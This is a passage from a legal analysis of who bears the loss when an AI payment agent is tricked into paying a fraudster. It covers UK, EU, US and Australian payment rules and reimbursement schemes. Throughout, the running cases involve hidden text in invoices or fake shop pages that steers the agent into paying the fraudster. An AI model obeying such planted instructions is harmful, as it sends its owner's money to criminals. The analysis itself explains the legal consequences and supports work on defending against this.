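Suppose the owner told her agent to pay suppliers' invoices below £1,000. Her bank could say she authorised the fraudulent payment because the agent had permission to send payments of that size. She could answer that she gave permission to pay her suppliers, and the fraudster was not one. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, rejects both views as general rules. Users would not trust agents if they bore the risk of every payment the software technically allowed, but automation could become uneconomic if providers paid for every result a user didn't expect.

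Courts have long dealt with similar disputes about people. In law, an agent acts for a principal, as a bookkeeper does when he pays a firm's bills. The bookkeeper has actual authority to do what the firm has told him to. He has apparent authority if the firm's own conduct leads an outsider, such as its bank, to reasonably believe that he may act for the firm. Apparent authority can bind the firm even when he disobeys instructions the bank didn't know about.

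A bookkeeper who falls for a fraud does not automatically exceed his actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A bookkeeper with general permission to pay suppliers may well have had actual authority to pay a convincing false invoice. This weakens the owner's argument, unless she had set a limit that the payment broke. If she had allowed payments only to accounts already on file, a payment to a new account would fall outside his actual authority, and the bank would have to rely on apparent authority.

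These rules are awkward to apply to software. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, discussed the problem in a July 2026 speech covered in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). A human agent who goes beyond his remit becomes responsible for what he does, but an AI agent cannot because it is not a legal person. Bailey asked whether an AI agent is really a tool, which would leave the principal liable for everything it does. A 2006 comment in the Restatement takes roughly that position, treating computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

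Calling the agent a tool helps the bank, but it doesn't settle what the customer consented to. A machine also carries out standing orders, and if the bank's computer sent one to the wrong account, nobody would say the customer had authorised that payment. But the bank knows who a standing order is meant to pay, whereas with an AI agent it may know only that the order arrived with the right credentials.

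As with the voluntary-parting exclusion, hidden text gives the owner a better argument than a false email does. An agent that obeys hidden text is arguably following the fraudster's instruction instead of hers, so her permission did not cover the payment, although the bank receives the same order in either case.

English law limits apparent authority in a way that might help a customer whose AI agent was tricked. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank can't rely on an agent's apparent authority when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer. Mrs Philipp lost because she had given the instructions herself. A court could apply similar reasoning to an AI agent if the bank had clear signs that an outsider was steering it, although a tricked AI agent is not the same as a dishonest employee.

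### The UK rules

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The owner can consent in advance, so she does not have to approve each invoice, but her consent must follow the form and procedure she agreed with her bank.

If the bank's terms treat an order sent with the owner's credentials as her consent, the bank would argue that the agent followed the agreed procedure. The owner would rely on the word "series", arguing that she consented to a series of payments to suppliers and that the £900 sent to an impostor was not part of it. Both arguments rest on the same regulation, which does not specify which prevails when the procedure was correct but the payee was wrong.

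Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects disputes to depend on three provisions: those covering consent, the payer's duty to follow the bank's terms, and the allocation of losses. He points out that nobody can apply the loss provision without first establishing whether the agent exceeded its authority.

If the agent's owner denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that someone used the owner's credentials does not necessarily prove that she consented. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects banks to find authorisation harder to prove as agents become more autonomous, which would mean they had to pay more refunds.

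The best evidence may be in the agent's logs. Ashfords recommends keeping the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on and the reason it did or didn't ask for confirmation. These records would support the owner's claim for a refund if they show she limited the agent to stored bank details, but would support the bank if they show she told it to accept updated details.

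If the payment was unauthorised, regulation 76 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* requires the bank to refund the £900 by the end of the business day after it learns of the unauthorised payment. The bank can delay the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the owner herself of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. She must tell the bank without undue delay after finding out about the payment, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

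The bank can refuse to bear the loss if the customer acted fraudulently, or if she broke certain duties deliberately or through gross negligence. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* also let the bank deduct up to £35 when someone has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, such as a card or online banking credentials. The deduction does not apply if she could not have detected the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment.

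The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, has described gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness, which is more than an ordinary mistake. It applies only to the customer's duties to follow the terms for using the payment instrument, report its loss or misuse promptly and take reasonable steps to keep credentials safe. Checking invoices is not one of those duties. An owner who pasted her banking password into an agent against her bank's terms would be in a much worse position than one who connected the agent through an interface the bank provided for that purpose.

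If the law required strong customer authentication and the bank skipped it, the customer could recover an unauthorised payment even if she had been grossly negligent. The missing check would not by itself make the payment unauthorised, though. UK law requires this authentication for many online payments, and it checks two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has, and a physical trait such as her face. Addleshaw Goddard says this becomes impossible when software pays without any involvement from the customer. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* is less pessimistic and mentions exemptions, including one for payees the customer has already listed as trusted, though the fraudster's account would not be on such a list.

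The agent may also reach the account through a payment initiation service provider, a regulated firm that sends payment orders to a customer's bank on her behalf. The firm must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a payment that the customer has notified to it. If the owner had named the supplier and its account, and the firm's agent replaced that account with the fraudster's, the firm would have broken this rule. If she had only asked it to pay whatever invoices arrived, she arguably never notified it of a payee, so it had none to change. Either way, her bank must first refund an unauthorised payment, and can then recover the money from the firm if it was at fault.

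Consumers, charities, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and modest turnover can't sign away most of these protections. A larger company can agree with its bank that the rules on proof and on the payer's share of the loss won't apply. The small business in this case therefore keeps its rights, but those of a larger one using the same agent would depend on its contract.

The owner's refund claim is therefore strong if she limited the agent to verified bank details and the bank knew about the limit. If she told only the agent about the limit, her claim is uncertain. If she let the agent decide whom to pay, a court would probably find that she authorised the payment, and she would have to claim under the separate reimbursement scheme for APP fraud.

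### The EU rules and their replacement

The EU's current rules are very similar because the UK regulations implemented an EU law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), before Brexit. Both require the payer and her provider to agree on the form of consent. Ashurst points out that if a shopper agrees with a merchant or an AI company that an agent may use her card, but her card issuer has not agreed to this, her agreement may not count as consent. That would strengthen her claim to a refund. But sharing card details with an AI company may also breach her duty to keep her credentials safe, in which case she could lose the refund.

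The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Berryman (2026) wrote a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the European Parliament still had to vote, so neither was yet law. In May, the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee had said she would recommend accepting the text without changes.

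According to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor, the Regulation's measures will start to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication in the EU's Official Journal. If the Regulation were published in January 2027, they would start to apply between July and October 2028.

The European Commission's original 2023 proposal replaced "consent" with "permission" but kept the test that a payment is authorised only if the payer has permitted it. The new wording would not settle whether permission to pay suppliers covers a payment to an impostor. Ashurst found only one reference to AI in the draft directive, in connection with fraud prevention.

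### US consumers and Regulation E

Regulation E protects US consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically, including by debit card. It would apply in the shopper case if the agent paid the $300 with a debit card, while a different set of rules covers credit cards. A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if it meets three conditions:

- a person other than the consumer initiated it
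- that person did so "without actual authority"
- the consumer received no benefit from it

Because the test is "actual authority", the bank can't win just by showing that it reasonably believed the order was genuine. Federal law also puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank. Carelessness matters less than in the UK, and a consumer who writes her PIN on her card does not lose protection. But if a thief has her card or code, she can lose up to $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she reports it later. If she still hasn't reported the problem 60 days after her bank sent the first statement showing an unauthorised transfer, she may also have to bear any further unauthorised transfers made after that.

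Regulation E has an exception that could defeat a consumer's claim over a payment made by an AI agent. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who initiated it, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this even when the person does more than the consumer allowed. If she lends her debit card to a friend to buy $20 of groceries and he spends $300, she is liable for the full $300.

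An AI agent can count as that friend only if it is a "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by Gamma Law, a US firm, which points out that AI systems have no legal personhood in the US, so a user, a developer or some other legal party must be responsible for what they do. If a court reads the definition literally, the exception can't apply to the agent itself.

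The shopper may still not get her money back, because the bank has two other arguments. It could say that she gave her card details to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation, so the exception applies to that company. This argument is fairly strong if the company stores the card and sends the payment, and weak if the software runs on her own laptop. The bank could also say that the agent was her tool, so she initiated the transfer herself. In that case, no "person other than the consumer" initiated it, and the transfer was authorised even without the exception.

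The shopper's best answer is that the fraudster initiated the transfer. If he used hidden text on the fake site to make the agent pay, he is a person, he had no authority, and she never gave him her card. The commentary already treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. The Eleventh Circuit's decision about InComm's telephone computers offers some support by analogy, since the court accepted that outsiders can use a victim's system by feeding it inputs. But the court was interpreting an insurance policy. The commentary's case also differs from the shopper's, because a thief who steals a card number gains control of it, while someone who misleads an agent once does not gain the same control.

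The argument mostly fails if the shop was a convincing copy with no hidden text. In that case, the agent chose the shop and paid it, as the shopper might have done herself. Regulation E would generally treat a payment she made to a fake shop as authorised. She would have a better chance disputing the payment on the grounds that the goods never arrived.

### US businesses and Article 4A

Regulation E does not protect businesses. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have enacted, governs the bank transfer in the company case. It is much friendlier to banks. A court would work through sections 202 and 203 roughly in this order:

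1. Did the company authorise the payment order, or does agency law bind it to the order? If so, the company bears the loss.
2. If not, had the company and its bank agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders really came from the company?
3. Was that procedure commercially reasonable? A judge decides this by looking at what the company asked for, what the bank knew about its usual payments, what alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use.
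4. Can the bank prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions the company had placed on its payments? If so, the order binds the company even though nobody authorised it.
5. Can the company prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled? If so, the loss goes back to the bank.

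The bank must return the $250,000 with interest if it fails at the second, third or fourth step, or if the company succeeds at the fifth. The company can lose the interest if it takes too long to report the problem.

The company might lose at the first step. It gave the agent credentials to send payment orders, and the bank had no reason to think the agent lacked authority. Apparent authority could therefore bind the company even if it had told the agent to pay only stored accounts. The company could reply that agency law doesn't apply because software can't legally be an agent. But a judge who accepted this would probably treat the agent as the company's tool, and the order as the company's own.

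If the company gets past that step, the security procedure is the next obstacle. A security procedure tests whether an order came from the customer, as this one did, and is not designed to establish whether the supplier is real. A bank that checked the agent's digital key and found it valid has complied, even if the decision to pay was a poor one.

The company could argue that a procedure built for people is not commercially reasonable for an agent. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, says agents can legitimately produce, within seconds, patterns of payments that look like fraud. It suggests that firms include the user's original instruction and the agent's identity and history in their fraud checks. A bank would have a harder case to defend if it knew its customer used an agent but switched off its usual alerts because the agent kept triggering them. In 2012, the First Circuit found that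 the procedure used by the bank of Patco, a Maine construction company, was commercially unreasonable, partly because the bank's software had flagged the thieves' transfers as high-risk and nobody at the bank had acted on the warnings.

A company that turns down a safer procedure can lose its claim against the bank. Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm, declined its bank's offer to require two employees to approve each wire transfer. Thieves who had stolen an employee's credentials then sent $440,000 abroad, and in 2014 the Eighth Circuit ruled that the firm had to bear the loss. A company that uses an agent so that nobody has to approve payments may well decline the same offer, and the bank will keep the signed refusal as evidence.

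The fifth step looks more promising for the company at first, because the agent is not a "person" whom the company entrusted with payments. But the company's employees are, and a judge might find that they indirectly caused the order by setting up the agent that sent it. The company's insurance claim could also hurt its case against the bank. To win under its computer fraud cover, the company wants to show that hidden text let the fraudster into its system. Under section 203, the same fact would leave the loss with the company, because the order came from someone who had gained access to its payment facilities. The company could argue that planting text in an invoice counts as entering data but not as gaining access, but that distinction might not hold up if the insurer and the bank compared its arguments.

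The company therefore probably can't recover the $250,000 from its own bank on this basis. The main exception would be if the company had told the bank in writing to accept orders only for accounts on an approved list, and the bank had agreed but then paid an account that wasn't on it. The bank would then fail the fourth step. A restriction that appears only in the agent's instructions would not have this effect. Section 4A-207 separately covers payments where the account number and the payee's name don't match, but any claim under it would mainly concern the fraudster's bank.

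### Where reform stands

The UK government has accepted that its rules may not suit payments made by AI agents. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, notes that the 2017 regulations predate this use of AI. Question 15 asks how the rules need to adapt, and gives authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments as examples. The consultation does not propose changes in any of these three areas.

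The Treasury is considering moving many detailed requirements out of legislation and into the FCA's rules, which the FCA could revise more quickly. It has already committed to doing this with strong customer authentication. It may keep important rights and protections in legislation, possibly including the right to a refund. If so, the FCA could decide how an agent proves its identity, while ministers decide who pays when the agent is tricked.

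In a separate plan published the same day, the Treasury gave "high" priority to a trust framework for agentic payments, according to Pinsent Masons. It would set out who is accountable when agents transact and how to resolve disputes, and include standards for identifying agents. The Treasury wants industry to lead on the standards but is open to legislating where that would add clarity.

In March the FCA said it would consider whether agentic payments needed new or different regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) saw as a step beyond its usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. In October Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA now plans a framework covering agents' identity,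 delegated authority, accountability and execution. Of these, delegated authority bears most directly on refunds.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, it asks regulated firms whose customers use agents to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs at all, and what liabilities they would take on by accepting them.

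This guidance does not change the refund rules, but it could affect how courts and ombudsmen apply them. A bank that has never asked about an agent's limits can say it had only the correct credentials to rely on. If it has asked, and the customer has answered that her agent may pay only stored accounts, the bank can hardly claim it was misled about the agent's authority when the agent pays a new account. Some banks may prefer to refuse agents' payments, which is also an option in the guidance. Others may ask for a mandate, which is a cryptographically signed record of what the customer allowed.

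The FCA has also published advice for consumers. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the advice describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each payment and setting limits in advance, and encourages people to find out what protection they have if a payment goes wrong. Many will struggle to get a clear answer. Pinsent Masons wrote in July that it was unclear who is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong, and called for clear rules covering error, hallucination and fraud.

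The US would have to reform the rules for consumers and businesses separately. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes Regulation E and its official commentary, so it could state whether someone who connects an agent to her account has given another "person" the means of access. Article 4A is state law, so a change to the model text would apply to companies only as each state's legislature adopted it. A company that wants protection sooner can ask its bank to agree in writing to a list of approved accounts.

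## Reimbursement schemes for authorised payments induced by fraud

If the owner in the small-business case authorised the £900 payment, her bank does not have to refund it as unauthorised, but it may still have to reimburse her under the UK's compulsory scheme for APP fraud, which began on 7 October 2024. The scheme is generous to people whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money, but it is unclear whether it covers fraud that tricked only their software.

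### Who and what the UK scheme covers

In *Specific Direction 20* (2024), the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the UK's payment networks, obliges banks and other payment service providers to reimburse victims. Pay.UK, which runs the Faster Payments network for near-instant bank transfers, sets out the detailed procedure in its *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026).

Before 2024 the UK relied on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, reports that the code covered around 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. In 2023 its members reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost. Banks outside the code reimbursed 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

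The compulsory scheme protects individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises, including the owner's business. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

The money must go through Faster Payments from one UK account to another that the victim does not control. The Bank of England has set similar rules for CHAPS, the network for large or urgent payments. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency. It therefore does not cover the shopper case or thefts like the one from Grok's wallet. The rules also do not strictly apply when the fraudster and victim use the same bank, because transfers between two accounts at one bank don't pass through Faster Payments.

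The scheme also excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine supplier over the quality or delivery of goods. If an agent chooses a real but unreliable supplier, the owner has to pursue the supplier.

The US has no equivalent for the company case and seems unlikely to get one soon. *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee declined to shift losses from authorised scams onto banks, preferring to give banks more time before they release deposited money.

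### From the report of a fraud to the refund

A claim over the £900 would go through these steps:

1. The owner reports the fraud to her bank, no more than 13 months after the payment.
2. Her bank notifies the fraudster's bank within two business hours. The fraudster's bank then has up to three business days to send anything relevant.
3. Her bank decides the claim and pays her within five business days of her report. It can pause that period while it waits for information, but it must decide by the end of the 35th business day.
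4. Within one business day of deciding, her bank asks the fraudster's bank for its share, which is due five business days later.
5. If the fraudster's bank recovers the stolen money, the two banks take back what they paid and the owner gets any remainder.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) limits the refund to £85,000 per claim. It had planned a limit of £415,000, and Which? reports that the regulator cut the figure after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. Few victims lose more than the limit. *PSR confirms implementation date for APP scam protections as 7 October* reports 411 cases above £85,000 in 2023, out of more than 250,000.

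The owner's bank may also hold back an excess, which works like an insurance deductible. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1* (2023) lets each bank set this at up to £100 per claim. A bank can't charge it to a vulnerable customer if the vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself from the scam.

| How the bank treats the excess | Owner receives | Owner bears | Her bank bears | Fraudster's bank bears |
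|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the full £100 | £800 | £100 | £400 | £400 |
| Chooses to charge nothing | £900 | £0 | £500 | £400 |
| Cannot charge it, because she is vulnerable | £900 | £0 | £450 | £450 |

In the middle row, the bank that chooses to waive the excess bears more than half the loss. The rules still calculate the other bank's half as if the first bank had charged the full £100, so the first bank covers that £100 itself.

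The excess could matter more for agents than for people, because agents may make many small payments. An owner who lost £90 could get nothing back. Several payments in one scam count as a single claim, though, with one excess and one limit. Suppose the agent paid 200 false invoices of £900 from the same fraudster before anyone checked. The business would recover only £84,900 of the £180,000 it lost. The PSR found that almost all high-value scams already consist of many smaller transactions, and an unsupervised agent could easily repeat that pattern.

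### Whether a deceived agent fits the definition

All of this assumes that the £900 payment was an APP scam as the scheme defines it. Under the direction, someone must act fraudulently or dishonestly to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to an account the consumer does not control. Either the recipient or the purpose of the payment must also be one the consumer did not intend.

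The requirement that a person acted dishonestly is easily met when a fraudster tricks an AI agent. The fraudster is a person even if he used AI to write the invoice, and sending it is dishonest whether or not anyone believes it. The requirement does exclude pure errors, such as the misread currency order that Lichtenberg imagined, because nobody acted dishonestly.

The three verbs are harder to apply to an AI agent. Persuading requires a mind to persuade, and deceiving arguably does too. But in ordinary English, people do speak of manipulating a machine, and RUSI uses that verb for what the fraudster does to the agent in its version of this case.

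However, the fraudster must manipulate "a consumer". This is the owner's main problem, because she never saw the invoice.

Her best answer is that the direction defines "consumer" to include an enterprise, so the victim here is the business and not the woman who owns it. A business can only be deceived through whoever or whatever acts for it. If a part-time bookkeeper had paid the invoice, no bank would refuse the claim because the owner hadn't read the invoice. A US company could make a similar argument from the word "you" in ISO's social engineering clause. Both arguments are weak in the same place, because courts are used to treating an employee's beliefs as the employer's, but it is unclear whether software has any beliefs to attribute to the business.

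An individual whose agent paid a false household bill could not use this argument, because the consumer in that case is a human being, and nobody deceived her.

The words about the intended recipient favour both of them. The owner meant to pay her supplier, and the money went to somebody else.

The scheme also requires that the victim authorised the payment. As under the 2017 regulations, consent to a series of payments is enough. The drafters were probably thinking of cases like a standing order that a fraudster tricks a customer into setting up. But here the owner gave her agent permission before any fraudster appeared.

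A bank could point to other signs that the drafters had only human victims in mind. The direction's introduction describes scams as deceiving "someone" into sending money. Under the rules, customers should heed warnings, which is hard to apply to a program. The word "agent" in the rules covers claims management companies and law firms that act for victims.

The scheme's purpose partly supports reimbursing the owner. The PSR wanted to reimburse most victims quickly and to give payment firms a reason to invest in preventing fraud. The fraudster's bank can look for suspicious accounts just as well when software sends the money. But the owner's bank can fairly object that it did not choose the agent or decide which emails the agent could read, and that better fraud screening would not make the agent harder to fool.

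The microbusiness probably has the stronger case here, mostly because the definition treats an enterprise as a consumer, while an individual probably has the weaker case. If the agent had shown the invoice to the owner and she had approved it, her claim would be straightforward, because the fraudster would have deceived a person through the agent. Human approval helps under social engineering cover for the same reason.

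### The gap between the two UK regimes

RUSI describes a gap that would arise if a bank could call an agent's payment too "authorised" for the unauthorised-payment rules, yet "not sufficiently human-led to qualify for APP-fraud reimbursement". The agent's owner would then recover nothing, even though each set of rules would protect her against a similar fraud.

Two law firms also write as if the existing scheme does not clearly apply. One of them, Pinsent Masons, expects in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* that regulators will need to extend the scheme to agents manipulated by prompt injection or by product listings designed to mislead software. It says regulators would have to define which losses count and who bears primary responsibility, including whether a developer should pay if the weakness was in the agent itself.

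Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) uses the scheme as an analogy for how regulators might handle agents. If they copied it, the two banks would split each loss equally. Freshfields warns that total losses could be large because agents can authorise payments so fast, and suggests that banks consider contracts that share the risk with agent developers.

The gap is narrower than it looks. If the bank says that the agent's payment order was the owner's own act, and so authorised, she can reply that the agent's mistake was also hers and that the fraudster therefore deceived her. The bank would be inconsistent if it treated the agent as the owner when the agent sends an order but as a separate machine when the agent reads an invoice.

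A more careful bank could rely only on the permission she gave in advance, and argue that she consented personally, when nobody was deceiving her. But this works only if her permission covered payments to new accounts. If she had limited the agent to stored bank details, she could instead claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. So the owner most at risk of getting neither a refund nor reimbursement is one who let her agent accept new bank details from incoming invoices. The bank would no doubt also point out that this is the least careful way to set up an agent.

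She doesn't have to choose a route when she reports the fraud. It makes sense for her to claim that the payment was unauthorised and, if the bank rejects that, that it was an APP scam. The difference is small for her. If the payment is treated as unauthorised, she would get £900 by the end of the next business day. If it is treated as an APP scam, she would get at least £800 within five business days, unless the bank pauses the deadline.

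The difference is larger for her bank. It would normally pay the whole £900 if the payment was unauthorised, but only £400 or £500 if it was an APP scam, because the fraudster's bank contributes the rest of the reimbursement. A bank that expects to pay something therefore has a reason to call the payment an APP scam.

The rules also make it risky for the owner's bank to refuse a claim. The fraudster's bank owes nothing towards a payment that the owner's bank makes after closing the claim, even if a court or ombudsman orders it. If the owner's bank charges the excess and accepts the claim at once, it pays £400, but if it refuses and later has to reimburse £800, it pays all of it. Leaving aside the cost of the dispute, refusal saves money only if there is less than an even chance that the owner will complain and win.

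The fraudster's bank has the opposite interest. It can use its three days to argue that nobody deceived a consumer, which would make any refund voluntary, and the rules don't require it to contribute to a voluntary refund. A dispute between two banks over £400 may therefore be the first test of whether the scheme covers AI agents.

### The standard of caution when nobody saw a warning

A bank can refuse an APP claim if the customer failed to take proper care, but the test is lenient. The rules ask her to do four things:

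- have regard to any warning from her bank or from a body such as the police
- report the scam promptly once she knows about or suspects it
- answer the bank's reasonable questions
- let the bank report the fraud to the police, or do so herself

The Payment Systems Regulator requires the bank to show that the customer failed to meet a standard through gross negligence, and the exception does not apply if vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. HSF Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024) calls the bar very low for customers and very high for banks, and notes that only the first of the four standards applies before the payment. Banks do not often succeed with this exception. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR publishes Q1 2026 APP scams reimbursement dashboard* reports that they rejected about 1,700 claims for lack of caution in the first quarter of 2026, or 2% of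 the total.

None of the four standards requires anyone to check an invoice. The owner did not breach them merely by letting software pay her bills.

In the small-business case, the most likely warning is from Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Frontier Economics says the service now covers around 99% of Faster Payments transactions. It is partly meant to stop frauds that redirect a genuine payment to a criminal's account. If the agent entered the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number, the service should normally have reported a mismatch.

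If the agent received that result and paid anyway, the bank would argue that it had delivered a warning through the channel its customer chose. The owner would argue that she never saw the warning, so she cannot have been grossly negligent in ignoring it. Her instructions to the agent would probably decide the matter. Telling an agent to proceed despite any warning looks like gross negligence. If she told it to stop and ask her whenever a name didn't match, but hidden text made it pay anyway, she took reasonable care and the software failed.

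Many owners will have done neither, because they never thought about warnings. That is ordinary carelessness at most, so their claims should survive.

To make sure the owner sees its warning, a bank can send it to her phone and hold the payment until she replies. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has given banks more time to do this by letting them delay an outgoing payment for longer if they suspect fraud. If she approved the payment after reading a clear warning, the bank could invoke the caution standard as usual.

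After a payment, the owner must report promptly on "learning or suspecting" that she is a victim, which raises the question of whether her agent's suspicions count as hers. If the agent noted on Monday that the account number looked odd, and she read its log three weeks later, the bank might argue that she had suspected fraud through her agent since Monday. That argument would be hard to reconcile with any claim by the bank that deceiving the agent did not deceive her.

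The bank may also ask for the agent's logs, which could be on the servers of a supplier that is slow to release them. An owner who passes on the request and follows up has hardly been grossly negligent, but the bank must still decide by the 35th business day, perhaps without the best evidence of what the agent read.

Vulnerability is harder to assess. A bank could argue that an owner's poor eyesight made no difference to a payment she never saw. But if she uses an agent because she can't read invoices herself, her eyesight is why no person checked the invoice.

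### What the first year showed

Frontier Economics published its evaluation on 1 July 2026. It used fraud data and evidence from firms and other stakeholders to compare the year after the scheme began with April to December 2023, before it existed. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, Frontier estimates that the scheme reduced APP losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Firms now reimburse 97% of claims within the scheme. Across all APP claims, including those outside it, the rate rose from 54% to 65%. After counting the extra costs to payment firms, Frontier estimates a short-term net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

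The firms with the most APP fraud beforehand improved the most. The PSR takes this as a sign that the incentives are working, since those firms stood to pay the most. That is plausible, but firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Other anti-fraud measures also changed around the same time. The PSR extended Confirmation of Payee to more firms in 2023 and 2024, and firms gained the power to delay suspicious payments three weeks after the scheme began. Frontier Economics concludes that the reimbursement requirement was a significant driver of what firms did but not the only one.

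Some critics had expected customers to take less care once they knew the bank would pay (moral hazard). The PSR reports no evidence of reckless behaviour, and no firms leaving the market. The finding on behaviour is reassuring about people who make their own payments, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because a customer could be careful herself and still choose a cheap, easily fooled agent, believing her bank would cover the losses.

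The evaluation covers only the scheme's first year. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, when victims of scams that unfold slowly had often not yet reported them. Its datasets also differ in coverage. Frontier Economics found that outcomes still vary between firms, and is unsure about the longer-term effects on competition and innovation.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says instead that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It attributes the discrepancy to timing, because Frontier dated each scam by the payment and UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also counts frauds outside the scheme, such as international payments, so some of the rise may come from criminals moving to payments that banks don't have to reimburse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports £316 million of APP losses in the first half of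 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. Frontier's estimate could still be right, because losses might have risen even faster without the scheme.

In February, before Frontier published, Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) attributed the phrase in its title to industry critics. UK Finance makes a milder version of the complaint in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). It accepts that the rules have helped victims, with 88% of in-scope losses reimbursed in the first year, but says they are not stopping the fraud. It wants tougher duties for the online platforms where many scams begin.

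The critics have a point about who can prevent a fraud, and it is stronger when an agent makes the payment. The company that builds an agent can make it more resistant to hidden text but contributes nothing under the scheme. The two banks pay, although neither may have known that an agent was involved.

### Narrower schemes elsewhere

Other governments have mostly chosen to make banks pay in fewer situations. None of the three schemes below clearly covers an agent that pays a false invoice.

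The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would add a refund for consumers tricked by someone impersonating their bank. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, the refund would apply only if the fraudster pretended to work for the bank and misused its name, email address or phone number. The consumer must promptly tell the police and the bank, and loses the refund if grossly negligent. The refund would not help in the small-business case, because the fraudster posed as a supplier and the victim is a business. Even if hidden text claimed to come from the bank's fraud team, the bank could object that the text manipulated an agent, not a consumer.

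Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, covers phishing cases in which a customer follows a link to a fake site and enters her login details, which a thief then uses to take her money. The bank pays if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending alerts about outgoing transactions. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, the phone company pays. Otherwise the customer bears the loss.

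The framework does not cover scams in which the customer sends the money herself. It would not apply in the three running cases, because the agent sent the money and nobody stole any login details. It comes closer to applying if a fake banking page tricks an agent into typing in its owner's password and a thief then uses it. The framework is meant to address that kind of theft, but a bank could still argue that the customer herself had not been deceived.

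Australia's Scams Prevention Framework could cover payments by a deceived agent more easily than the other two schemes. It requires banks, phone companies and some digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, and victims, including small businesses, can seek compensation from a firm that failed to do so. Compensation therefore depends mainly on what the firm did and less on what the victim believed. The law defines a scam as a direct or indirect attempt to deceive a consumer, and a lawyer could argue that planting text for someone's agent to read is an indirect attempt.

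The victim would still have to show that a firm had failed to meet its obligations, and a bank that had met its own would owe nothing. An Australian owner of an AI agent is therefore more likely than a British one to qualify as a victim, but less likely to be reimbursed if she does.

The Australian scheme is also not yet fully in operation. The country's financial complaints body will start hearing complaints under it in March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). The Australian National Audit Office found that the government had completed 60 of 163 implementation tasks by March 2026.

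### What the UK regulator plans to change

The PSR could settle the question in Britain by rewriting its definition. It plans to consult on changes to the scheme in December 2026, publish its decision in May 2027 and bring the changes into force within six months of that. It had not published the consultation by 4 December.

The Payment Systems Regulator's roadmap (2026) does not mention AI agents. Its expected topics include claims that a bank can't resolve within 35 business days, how to treat money that a victim received back from a fake investment, and new data on the platforms that fraudsters use. The regulator also promises to consider guidance on the standard of caution, which would be a natural place to explain what a customer must do about warnings that only her agent receives. Settling whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the customer would require a change to the definition,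 or a ruling from a court or ombudsman.

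## Card disputes and signed agent mandates

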